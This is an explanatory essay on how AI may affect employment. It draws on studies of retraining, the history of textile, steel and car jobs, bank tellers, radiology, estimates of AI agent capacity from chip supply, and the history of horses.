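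Workers from exposed occupations who trained for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 per cent less than exposed workers who chose more general training. Even so, Hyman and colleagues estimate that in 25 to 40 per cent of occupations, workers can move to more AI-intensive work and earn more. Much of this evidence comes from before ChatGPT, when the tasks in question were mostly routine office work that ordinary software was taking over.

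The gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a training certificate helps most when firms are considering applicants they would normally turn down. But Card and others, reviewing more than 200 evaluations, found that programmes for the unemployed appear to work better when jobs are scarce. We can learn little from either finding about an economy in which the jobs people train for are permanently disappearing.

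Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers lose their jobs in a city where hospitals have 300 vacancies for billing staff, and 500 of the bookkeepers take a billing course. If the hospitals prefer trained applicants, 300 of the 500 trainees find work and none of the other bookkeepers do. An evaluator who compared the trainees with the others would conclude that the course raised employment from zero to 60 per cent. But without the course, the hospitals might have filled the same 300 posts by training new staff on the job.

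If AI took over most billing work too, leaving the hospitals with only 50 vacancies, the same course could get jobs for at most 10 per cent of its students, even if it were taught equally well. Training can still help if it leads to an occupation with unfilled vacancies, or if a lack of trained people is stopping employers from expanding. In an economy where AI is shrinking many office occupations at once, a programme's past success would be weak evidence that it will work again.

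### Retirement, turnover and the speed of job losses

An occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job if it shrinks slowly enough, because some people retire or change careers every year and employers can choose not to replace them.

Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people and 3 per cent of them leave each year. If the number of jobs falls by 40 per cent over 20 years, it shrinks by about 2.5 per cent a year. In the first year employers cut 2,500 jobs while 3,000 people leave, so they need no layoffs and can hire 500 newcomers.

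If the same 40 per cent fall takes only 4 years, employers must cut about 12 per cent of the remaining jobs each year. In the first year they cut 12,000 jobs while 3,000 people leave on their own, so 9,000 are displaced. Over the 4 years, about 10,000 people leave on their own and 30,000 lose their jobs. If 3 per cent leave each year, employers need about 17 years to cut 40 per cent of the jobs without layoffs.

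Real declines are rarely so even. According to Quartz, American manufacturing employment fell from 19.6 million in June 1979 to 11.5 million in December 2009. That is 41 per cent over 30 years, or less than 2 per cent a year. If the decline had been steady, ordinary departures could have accounted for all of it. Instead the jobs disappeared in five bursts, each tied to a recession, and many were lost when whole plants closed. A forecaster who knows only the average rate of decline can therefore badly underestimate the number of layoffs.

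An average rate of turnover can mislead in the same way. A telephone company had to connect every call by hand until the day it converted to a dial system, so it could not let its staff shrink during the two or three years of preparation. If a company with 40 per cent annual turnover could have stopped hiring for that time, it would have had 36 per cent of its operators left after two years and 22 per cent after three, and could have avoided most layoffs. The high turnover also came largely from young women who stayed briefly, so it did not help the older operators who had planned to stay.

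Even when an occupation shrinks without layoffs, it harms young people who can no longer enter it, as happened in factories facing Chinese competition. But they have usually spent less time on one skill than someone who has practised it for twenty years, so they can choose another occupation more easily. This probably explains much of the difference between the women who were already operators and those who would have become operators a few years later.

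The gradual national switch to dial telephones also helped displaced operators. Some exchanges still needed operators decades after others had converted, so they could move to a city that had not yet switched.

### How well placed are workers exposed to AI?

Manning and Aguirre tried to estimate which American workers would cope best with losing a job to AI. Their adaptive capacity index covers 356 occupations and gives equal weight to the typical worker's savings, the share of workers aged 55 or over, the density of jobs where the workers live, and how well their skills would transfer to other occupations. In an occupation that scores 75, the average worker is better placed than 75 per cent of the American workforce.

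In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared this index with the AI exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that the Economic Innovation Group also used. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter on that measure, and about 86 per cent of them are women.

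Most of the 6.1 million do clerical work. The 1.7 million general secretaries and administrative assistants are in the 14th percentile for adaptive capacity, and the 2.5 million general office clerks are in the 22nd. Financial analysts, who are about as exposed as the clerks, are in the 99th. Secretarial work gave many young women an alternative to the switchboard in the 1920s and 1930s, but it is now one of the larger occupations whose workers may find it hard to move into other work.

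Some 26.5 million highly exposed workers, or 71 per cent, score above the median on the index, compared with 50 per cent of all workers. Half of all workers would be above the median whatever the state of the economy, so the index shows that highly exposed workers are generally better placed than other Americans, but not that they would cope well.

Their advantage also comes mostly from savings and location. Exposure to AI correlates at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with the density of local jobs, but only 0.23 with the transferability of skills. Savings help people who lose a job pay their bills and search for longer, but may not lead to a better job. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which severance payments worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but did not noticeably raise their pay afterwards.

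The measure of transferability also doesn't account for the total number of jobs available. It is the average similarity between a worker's occupation and all other occupations, with more weight given to large occupations and those officially projected to grow. Suppose a worker could move into only two occupations, one with 80,000 jobs and a similarity of 0.9, and another with 20,000 jobs and a similarity of 0.4. The average is 0.8. If AI halved the number of jobs in both, the average would still be 0.8, because their relative sizes would be unchanged. A financial analyst could therefore keep a near-perfect score while every occupation she might move into was shrinking.

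Manning and Aguirre warn that skills which transfer well today might lose their value if AI made them redundant in many occupations at once. They also note that displaced clerks who moved into childcare could crowd that occupation even if AI never affected it directly. Manning and colleagues add that most of the evidence behind the index comes from local job losses, in which related occupations elsewhere remained stable. The index is therefore most useful for predicting who would struggle in a small or moderate shock.

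Papanikolaou, discussing an earlier version of the work, objects that it also matters how the exposure is spread across a job's tasks. If a tool does only an economist's expense reports, she has more time for research and may become more valuable. If a machine can do most of the tasks in a job, as with the telephone operators, the worker has few other tasks to move to. Two occupations with the same average exposure could therefore fare quite differently.

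He also doubts that the index treats age and wealth correctly. It counts youth as an advantage, but young workers have more to lose from a lasting pay cut because most of their lifetime earnings are ahead of them. It leaves out the value of people's homes, where many households keep most of their savings. He would prefer to weight the four parts by how much each has helped displaced workers in the past, instead of equally.

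Manning and Aguirre intend their index only to show whom displacement would hurt most, so the 6.1 million is not a forecast of how many people will be hurt. The actual number could be much smaller if most exposed clerks keep their jobs, or much larger if AI displaces many of the 26.5 million and their savings run out before they find a suitable job.

### A model in which unemployment stays low

Papanikolaou also co-wrote a more hopeful forecast, *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper simulates large improvements in AI by 2042 and finds that American unemployment stays below 6.5 per cent in the long run, as long as AI and workers continue to complement each other.

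Each worker in the model has some skills that AI can take over and some that it cannot. Firms need data on how people do the work before they can automate it, which they collect from their own staff or buy. A firm with enough data can automate part of a job and keep the worker for the rest, or automate the whole job and dismiss the worker. Unemployed workers can pay to retrain, which gives them more of the skills that AI cannot take over.

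A firm's choice depends heavily on how well workers and AI combine. If *h* is the worker's remaining skill and *d* is the firm's data, a partly automated job produces, before costs:

(*h*^ρ + *d*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ = 1, they are perfect substitutes and their contributions add up. When ρ is below 1, they are worth more together than apart.

Suppose *h* and *d* both equal 1. If ρ is 1, the worker and the AI produce 2 units together, and the AI produces 1 unit alone, so the firm loses 1 unit by dismissing the worker. If ρ is 0.5, they produce 4 units together, so the firm loses 3 units by dismissing the worker. Chequer and colleagues estimate ρ at 0.48, so in their model a firm usually has good reason to keep its staff.

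The table gives some of the long-run results. Higher exposure means that the share of new workers' skills that can be automated rises ninefold, to 75 per cent.

| Change in the model | Unemployment | Retraining rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 17.4% |
| Cost of using AI falls by 90% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Higher exposure | 6.3% | 68.7% |
| AI and workers become perfect substitutes | 5.6% | 32.8% |
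| Perfect substitutes and higher exposure | 14.8% | 62.0% |

Chequer and colleagues attribute the low unemployment partly to retraining, but retraining alone does not explain it. When exposure rises, 68.7 per cent retrain and unemployment reaches 6.3 per cent. When AI also becomes a perfect substitute for workers, 62 per cent still retrain, but unemployment reaches 14.8 per cent. The low unemployment depends mainly on the assumption that firms will keep getting much more from AI and a worker together than from either separately.

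The estimate of ρ comes from firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022. At those firms, wages grew 2 to 3 per cent faster for the workers most exposed to AI than for their colleagues. This is evidence that AI made those workers more valuable. Because it compares people within the same firm, it does not merely reflect successful firms adopting AI. But at firms that reduced their workforce because of AI, two years after adoption began, wage growth was about 6 to 7 per cent lower for the most exposed workers than for their colleagues.

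The technology of 2021 and 2022 is also a poor guide to the technology of 2042. Most of those firms adopted AI before ChatGPT existed, and Chequer and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may miss the effects of modern systems. They argue that workers will still be needed, partly citing research showing that AI models deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on their own output. This argument is weaker in programming and mathematics, where a system can generate many answers, check which are correct and learn from those.

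In the model, retraining also always gives people skills that AI cannot take over, but a real bookkeeper who trains in data analysis might find that AI can do that work too by the time she graduates.

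## When does cheaper production raise employment, and when does it cut it?

Retraining leads to a job only if some occupation is hiring. An occupation can hire even while machines take over much of its work, if customers buy enough additional output. In the hot-dog economy, a machine halved the labour needed for each hot dog, so hot-dog making would have gained jobs only if sales had more than doubled.

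The American cotton textile, steel and car industries grew in this way for decades, adding workers while output per worker rose sharply, and only later began to shed them. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school, describes this pattern in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), using data going back two centuries.

### Textiles, steel and cars

American textile makers adopted the power loom in 1814. Over the nineteenth century, output per hour of work in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold. If Americans had kept buying the same amount of cloth, the industry would have needed about a thirtieth of the labour. Instead they bought a hundred times as much, which took more than three times the labour. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, adds that power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew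 and their pay rose sharply late in the century. The new jobs were for machine weavers, and booming sales of cloth did not protect Britain's hand-loom weavers.

The steel industry began to grow rapidly after American firms adopted the Bessemer steelmaking process in 1856, and the car industry after Henry Ford introduced his assembly line in 1913. Employment in the car industry peaked almost a century after employment in textiles did.

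The number of production workers making cotton and synthetic cloth later fell from about 350,000 in 1950 to 16,000 in 2011, while the number in steel fell from 550,000 to 100,000. Output per hour had been rising all along, so automation alone cannot explain why employment in these industries grew in one period and shrank in another.

Foreign competition explains some of the job losses in textiles and steel, but not most of them. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) estimates that rising productivity and weak growth in demand alone would have caused losses equal to 71 per cent of the actual total in textiles between 1950 and 2011, and 80 per cent in steel. After 1995, however, the figure for textiles was only 35 per cent. Most of the later textile losses came from the collapse of American clothing manufacturers, who had bought the cloth and could not compete with foreign rivals.

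### Why buyers respond less as a product gets cheaper

Bessen's explanation starts from an 1844 observation by the French engineer Jules Dupuit. A product has many uses, and people value some of them much more than others. A family will pay a high price for its first set of clothes, but it will buy cotton curtains only if cloth is cheap. When the price is high, people can't yet afford many of these uses, so a price cut brings in a lot of new sales. Once people have their clothes, sheets and curtains, another price cut brings in very few.

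Suppose a coat takes 8 hours to make and costs $8, and each new generation of machines halves both. The sales in this table are invented.

| Price of a coat | Coats sold | Hours per coat | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| $4 | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| $2 | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| $1 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| $0.50 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

The machines improve at the same rate throughout. Employment rises at first because many people want a coat but can't afford one, and falls later because nearly everyone already has one.

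Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, fall steeply in all three industries.

| | Cotton textiles | Steel | Cars and lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early elasticity | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
| Late elasticity | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |
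| Yearly growth in output per hour | 2.9% (1820–1995) | 2.4% (1860–1982) | 1.4% (1910–2007) |

An older theory attributes the pattern to income rather than price, because people spend a smaller share of their money on necessities as they get richer. That fits the recent decline, but it cannot easily explain why Americans bought so much more cloth in the nineteenth century, when cloth was no less of a necessity. Prices also changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, income per person rose about thirtyfold, while the inflation-adjusted price of cotton cloth fell roughly a thousandfold.

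Bessen's model fits the history closely, but so would many others. Output per hour rose so steadily that its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed gradually. When he replaced it with the calendar year in a simpler version of the analysis, the predictions for textiles and steel were almost the same. The figures for cars are the weakest, because he had no suitable price series and had to infer prices from productivity. The general pattern of strong demand followed by weak demand is much more certain than any individual elasticity.

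He also looked for the same pattern in the effects of computers. He expected them to have eliminated more jobs in manufacturing, because he thought demand for factory goods was closer to saturation than demand for most services. Between 1984 and 2007, average computer use was associated with a loss of about 3 per cent of jobs a year in manufacturing industries and a gain of about 1 per cent a year elsewhere. This is only a correlation, but it fits his theory.

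### How elasticity determines employment

The rule behind the coat table is short. Employment equals total output divided by output per worker. Suppose output per worker doubles and the price halves. If ε is the price elasticity of demand, then:

sales multiply by 2^ε

employment multiplies by 2^ε ÷ 2, which is 2^(ε − 1)

If the elasticity is 1.5, sales rise to 2.83 times their original level and employment rises by 41 per cent. If it is 0.5, sales rise to only 1.41 times their original level and employment falls by 29 per cent. If it is exactly 1, sales double and employment stays the same.

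In this model, the elasticity of demand determines whether an industry gains or loses jobs, and faster technical progress speeds up that change. This contradicts the common belief that AI will destroy jobs because it is improving quickly, although rapid progress also brings an industry sooner to the point where its customers have enough.

The rule assumes that the whole saving reaches customers. A firm with no competitors might keep its price unchanged, and then sales would not rise and it would need half as many workers. Even in a competitive industry, the price halves only if costs other than wages fall too. Suppose wages make up half the price of a product and the other costs stay the same. Doubling output per worker then lowers the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 54 per cent and employment falls by 23 per cent, whereas under the simple rule employment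 would rise by 41 per cent. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep employment unchanged.

This was not much of a problem in Bessen's industries, because over the long run prices fell about as fast as output per worker rose. (Steel was an exception after 1974, when energy and materials became much more expensive.) It could be a bigger problem with AI in businesses where salaries are a small part of what the customer pays.

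The rule also assumes that the elasticity stays constant, which is reasonable for a modest price cut but not for a very large one. In the coat table, a forecaster who took the elasticity from the first price cut would expect jobs to keep growing with every further cut. Finally, the rule assumes that every extra unit still takes some human work.

### Bank tellers and the half of the story that people repeat

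The cash machine is the best-known modern example of a machine adding jobs. Schickling (2026), an economist at the investment firm Vanguard, used it to argue that the outcome of automation is less stark than people fear. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, calls it "the ATM paradox".

American banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits. Between 1988 and 2004, according to Bessen, the number of tellers needed to run a branch in an average urban market fell from 20 to 13. But because branches were cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. The remaining tellers spent more of their time getting to know customers and selling them other services.

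Together, those two figures imply a 7 per cent fall in teller jobs, since a bank with 100 branches and 20 tellers in each would have gone from 2,000 tellers to 143 × 13, or 1,859. Bessen claimed in 2015 that teller jobs did not decline as the machines spread, and popular versions now say that the machines created jobs. The total number of tellers did rise, from around 500,000 in the 1980s to nearly 600,000 in 2010, according to CCIA. But cash machines were not the only reason. Bessen, quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, says that banks also opened branches because of deregulation and for marketing.

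Teller employment then fell, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected it to grow slightly, from 560,000 in 2010 to 567,300 by 2020. Its *Tellers* puts the number in 2025 at 339,200, 39 per cent fewer than in 2010, and projects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035. The main reason it gives is that customers can now bank online and deposit cheques by phone, so they visit branches less and banks close them. *The Decline of Bank Branching*, a study of openings and closures from 2001 to 2023, reports that the pandemic sped up closures by making customers more reliant on digital banking.

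Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, but phone banking apps later gave customers a reason not to visit them. Bessen's model assumes that no rival product is improving quickly. Once apps made that assumption false, making branches cheaper could no longer save tellers' jobs.

People probably tell only the first half of the story because it is surprising, and because it was nearly the whole story when Bessen popularised it. The warning signs were easy to miss, even for people looking for them. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* noted that the United States had 18 per cent more branches in 2017 than in 2000, and that a 2003 law had helped people to deposit cheques from their phones. It treated the survival of branches as good news for tellers, who had numbered well over half a million in 2010. The full story offers little reassurance about AI. Teller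 employment held up for about three decades after cash machines took over some of the work, but mobile banking then made visits to a branch unnecessary and cut employment by more than a third in half that time.

### Radiology

Radiologists have become the standard example of AI failing to destroy jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports a persistent shortage of radiologists, with some hospitals and imaging centres more than a month behind. *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* reports that the number of radiologists has grown by 17 per cent since 2016 and that their average salary has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000.

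The evidence does not show that this is a case of elastic demand, though it looks like one. The rule works through lower prices, and radiologists' pay has risen by more than 60 per cent, which does not suggest that their work has become cheaper. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) points out that the population is ageing and cancer rates are rising. Doctors would therefore be ordering more scans even without AI. Patients with insurance also rarely pay the full price of a scan, which weakens the usual link between price and demand.

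AI may still have added to the volume of scans. Slashdot's *AI Led To an Increase In Radiologists, Not a Decrease* summarises an argument by the Financial Times journalists John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor that AI tools increase the number of scans and create new work overseeing the tools. If so, some of the hiring could be temporary. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist interviewed by Issue Number One, compares medical AI to the self-driving cars of about 2010, which needed more people than ordinary cars did.

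Radiologists' jobs have other protections. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 system that could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But many tools recognise only common abnormalities and do worse outside test conditions, according to A Learning Day's *AI isn’t replacing radiologists* (2025), a summary of her article. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to accept systems that work without a doctor, and radiologists spend most of their time on things other than reading scans, such as talking to patients and colleagues.

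Those legal barriers make radiology a weak precedent for other jobs. West (2025) argues in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* that the law does not allow patients to replace a human radiologist with AI. We therefore cannot tell from the last ten years how many patients or hospitals would have done so if they could. Hinton was badly wrong about employment, but his critics often overestimate how much evidence they have about demand.

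### Software and translation

For software, the rule applies to the price of development. Programmers' jobs depend on how much new software, and how many changes to existing software, people order when that price falls. A cheaper subscription to a finished program can attract a million new customers without giving programmers any work, because copying the program costs almost nothing.

Suppose AI doubles what a programmer can produce and halves the price of development. If clients then order three times as much software, programming jobs rise by half. If they order only 50% more, a quarter of the jobs disappear. There is probably a lot of unmet demand, since many small firms use spreadsheets because custom software is too expensive. That is a reason to expect job growth at first, as with cotton in 1814, but it doesn't tell us how much more clients would order. Hiring figures alone can't show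 whether AI is adding or cutting jobs, because firms also hire fewer programmers when borrowing is expensive or business is slow.

Translation has even more room to grow, since most of what people write is never translated. But much of the new work needs no translator. Suppose translators translate 1,000 pages at an hour per page. AI then makes translation so cheap that clients want 10,000 pages, but they pay a person to check only 500 of them, at half an hour each. The volume rises tenfold, while the human work falls from 1,000 hours to 250. Someone who looked only at page counts and prices would find very elastic demand and wrongly predict a boom in translation jobs.

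The same could happen in software if AI agents write, test and repair programs by themselves. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, considers jobs made up of clean, checkable tasks among the most at risk. According to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, he argues that the price of such a task collapses once AI can do it, and that the job survives only if demand, regulation or a preference for humans protects it. Demand can protect the job only while people still do part of the extra work.

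### When an extra unit needs no human work

Bessen's rule, like the hot-dog arithmetic, applies only while machines still need human help. Once they don't, he writes, demand for the product no longer affects how many people are employed to make it.

He thought this was rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. But he counted an occupation as surviving even if hardly anyone still worked in it, so his list leaves out telephone operators, even though dial exchanges removed most of their work.

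In a paper he presented in 2017, Bessen expected most automation by AI to remain partial for another ten or twenty years, because the systems of the time failed badly at many things people do. He declined to predict further ahead, partly because AI might by then replace people in many more occupations and partly because customers might already be buying as much as they wanted. Nearly a decade later, AI systems can do much that they could not do then, which weakens his reason for expecting partial automation.

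### The last human task

Machines may do nearly all of a job while a person must still do the rest, a case between ordinary automation and full replacement. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automated 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers whose work is 90 per cent automated might have less work to do, in which case there would be fewer lawyers.

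Whether cheaper production raises or cuts employment depends in large part on the elasticity of demand. If a case takes a lawyer a tenth of the time it used to, a law firm needs ten times as many cases to keep all its lawyers busy. If lawyers' time accounted for the whole fee, the fee could fall by 90 per cent, and an elasticity of 1 would be enough. If their time accounted for half the fee, the fee could fall by at most 45 per cent, and the elasticity would have to be about 3.9, which is higher than Bessen's estimate for steel in 1860.

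This calculation leaves out any improvement in the lawyers' work. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) argues that automating some tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable. Its model builds on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory describes work in which one bad step can ruin the whole product, so the value of the output depends on the quality of all the tasks multiplied together.

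Suppose a job has four tasks, the worker has 8 hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it. Her output is the four qualities multiplied together. If she gives each task 2 hours, she produces 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If machines take over two of the tasks and do them as well as she did, she can spend 4 hours on each of the others, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4, or 64. Even if the quality of the machines' work were only 1.5, output would be 36. The firm gains as long as the machines are more than half as good as she was, because they free her to spend more time on the remaining tasks.

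Her pay may rise, unless almost anyone could do the remaining tasks, as was the case for Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks. The number of jobs still depends on demand. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, one worker can make them all and the other nine lose their jobs.

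Suppose machines of quality 2 take over a third task. The worker spends all 8 hours on the last one, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 8, again 64. If a machine of quality 2 did that task too, output would fall to 16, so the worker accounts for three-quarters of what the firm produces. But a machine of quality 8 would match her, and she would add nothing. The firm would keep her only if she cost less than the machine.

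Employers also have more reason to automate the last task in a job than any earlier one. Imas gives the example of a $10 million automation project. If it removes one task out of twenty, the firm still has to pay someone to do the other nineteen, but if it removes the only task left, the firm saves the whole salary. He therefore worries more about long-distance lorry drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who do many different things. But one reader of his essay suggested that the consultants' value might keep rising as AI took over their tasks one by one, until a firm could automate the last task and replaced them all at once.

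How well a varied job protects the worker also depends on whether the employer can split it up. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. In a weak bundle, the employer can give that task to AI and pay a person to do only the other. The job becomes narrower, and if demand is inelastic enough, fewer people are employed to do it. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks would cost too much, so the worker keeps the whole job and AI helps her do it better. Garicano thinks radiology is a strong bundle, because the person who interprets a difficult scan also has to discuss it with surgeons and patients.

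A strong bundle of tasks may not stay strong, however. Gans points out that once AI reads the scans, a hospital could keep one broad clinical job or divide the work between a senior doctor who advises colleagues and a specialist who monitors the AI. Employers reorganised whole factories and offices to make use of earlier machines, and they have the same reason to do the same for AI. High pay and plentiful vacancies in a partly automated occupation show that its remaining human tasks are valuable now, but that value also gives employers a reason to try to automate them.

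## How does the supply of AI labour differ from the supply of foreign workers?

An employer's incentive to replace a worker depends on the replacement's cost and supply. In the outsourcing years, the replacement was another person, usually in a poorer country. There were many such workers, but their number was limited, their pay rose as firms hired them, and they spent part of their wages on other people's products.

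### The workers behind outsourcing

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman estimated that China, India and the former Soviet bloc, by opening to trade, had increased the world economy's labour pool from about 1.5 billion workers to about 3 billion by 2000. This figure overstates the competition an American factory worker faced, because most of the new workers farmed or served customers in their own countries. More than 150 million people moved from China's countryside to its cities, but this took decades. The supply was also limited, and China's working-age population stopped growing in the early 2010s.

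Factories in China had to pay more as they hired more workers. By the Chinese government's figures, which leave out many small private firms, the average urban wage rose from about 9,300 yuan a year in 2000 to about 36,500 in 2010, roughly tripling after inflation. Some makers of clothes and shoes moved on to Vietnam and Bangladesh, where wages then rose too. An American plant that had survived until 2010 therefore faced a smaller gap in labour costs than it had ten years earlier.

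China's spending on American goods did the least to limit the shock. These exports grew from about $16 billion in 2000 to about $92 billion in 2010, which created some jobs, but China still ran a large trade surplus.

### AI labour grows with the number of chips

It takes about two decades to raise and educate a worker. Training an AI model is expensive, but a company does it once and can then run copies on as many suitable chips as it can get.

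Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how much work those chips could do. They write for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. High-bandwidth memory is the part in shortest supply, so they used projected shipments of it from 2025 to 2027 to work out how many top-end chips it could equip, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model.

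Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips produced in three years could run 33 to 171 million agents at a time using the most capable models. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could supply as many hours as about 8 billion full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Even at the low end, three years of chip production would supply the equivalent of 140 million full-time employees, which is close to the number of people who moved to China's cities.

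The estimate counts the hours that agents run, not how much useful work they do. An agent may do a person's day of work in an hour, or it may spend that hour producing something nobody can use. The estimate also assumes that every chip runs agents all the time. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume that only a fifth of the computing power serves paying customers. Applying that assumption here would reduce the lower range to between 28 and 140 million full-time workers.

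The rate of growth has even less precedent in the history of trade. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. At the 4.6-fold rate, capacity doubles in under six months, whereas the doubling Freeman describes took about a decade. That pace probably won't last, because much of the growth came from chips becoming better at running agents, and the computing power of new chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

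Chinese wages rose, while the price of AI has fallen. Epoch AI researchers found that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. They measured this on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, so the cost of doing a whole job has probably not fallen at the same rate.

### What holds the supply back

Running a model costs money, even though copying it is nearly free. Li and Bye calculate that this fifth of the computing power would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. Dividing this by the number of hours the agents would work gives a price between about $9 and $92 an hour, depending on which ends of the revenue and hours ranges are combined. The best agents therefore cost about as much per hour as people do, and are cheap only where they work much faster.

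Money also limits how fast the supply of AI labour can grow. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. For the computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold annually, spending on chips must therefore rise by about 68 per cent a year. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. If all of it grew at that pace, it would pass $4.5 trillion in three years. Companies could pay for that only if AI were already earning enormous sums, presumably by doing much of the world's work.

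Electricity may limit the supply of AI labour sooner. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, now measures hardware by how many agents it can run per megawatt.

Demand may also outrun supply for a while. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year and demand at current prices roughly 10-fold, though it calls both estimates highly uncertain. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend $300 a day on AI. If demand keeps growing this fast, the best models will become more expensive to use, much as Chinese labour did. But while higher wages in Guangdong could not increase the number of young people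 in China, higher prices for computing power give companies a reason to build more chip factories and power stations, even if these take years to finish.

The limit is stricter for physical work. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that even if robots' abilities improved overnight, factories would still have to build each robot from physical components.

### Where the earnings go

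An AI agent earns no wage and buys nothing, so its effect on demand depends on what its owners and customers do with the money it earns or saves them. In this respect AI compares favourably with Chinese competition, at least for Americans. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. When an American furniture plant lost its customers to a Chinese rival, the income went abroad and China saved much of it. If an American data centre takes over the work of an American office, more of the income stays in the United States, where customers might receive it and the government can tax it, though the office workers may get none of it.

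### What happened to the horses

In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief gave the best-known warning about a general substitute for labour, comparing workers with horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* retells his argument and adds the earlier, much more cheerful part of the story.

For a long time, new technology did not reduce the demand for horses. England's canal age began around 1750. A horse can pull about 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, so some observers concluded that the country would soon need far fewer horses. But canals made transport so much cheaper that people shipped far more goods, and overall demand for horses held steady or grew. It is unclear whether the canal routes themselves employed more horses than before.

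Railways were a more direct threat to working horses. In 1831 a coach owner predicted "annihilation", and he was right about routes like his. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but by 1833 only one did. But trains also brought goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to carry them the last few miles. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses per person was still rising in 1900.

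The internal combustion engine then arrived and improved until it could both plough and haul. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses, and a 1915 sales booklet told farmers they would always need some horses for light jobs. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5 per cent had a tractor and no horses or mules. But the country's horse population had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950, and 85 per cent by 1960.

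A forecaster in 1900 could have said accurately that 150 years of machines had not put horses out of work, but each of those machines had left some work that only horses could do.

### A best use is not a living wage

Many economists reject the comparison because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in the task that requires her to give up the least other work, and even someone who is bad at every task has one. Joel Mokyr and colleagues used this idea in 2015 to argue that even with far better robots, "most workers will still have useful tasks to perform".

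*Learning (more) from horse employment history* tests this with a farm example. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (for example, 5 tons for one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs and the horse gives up only 5, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

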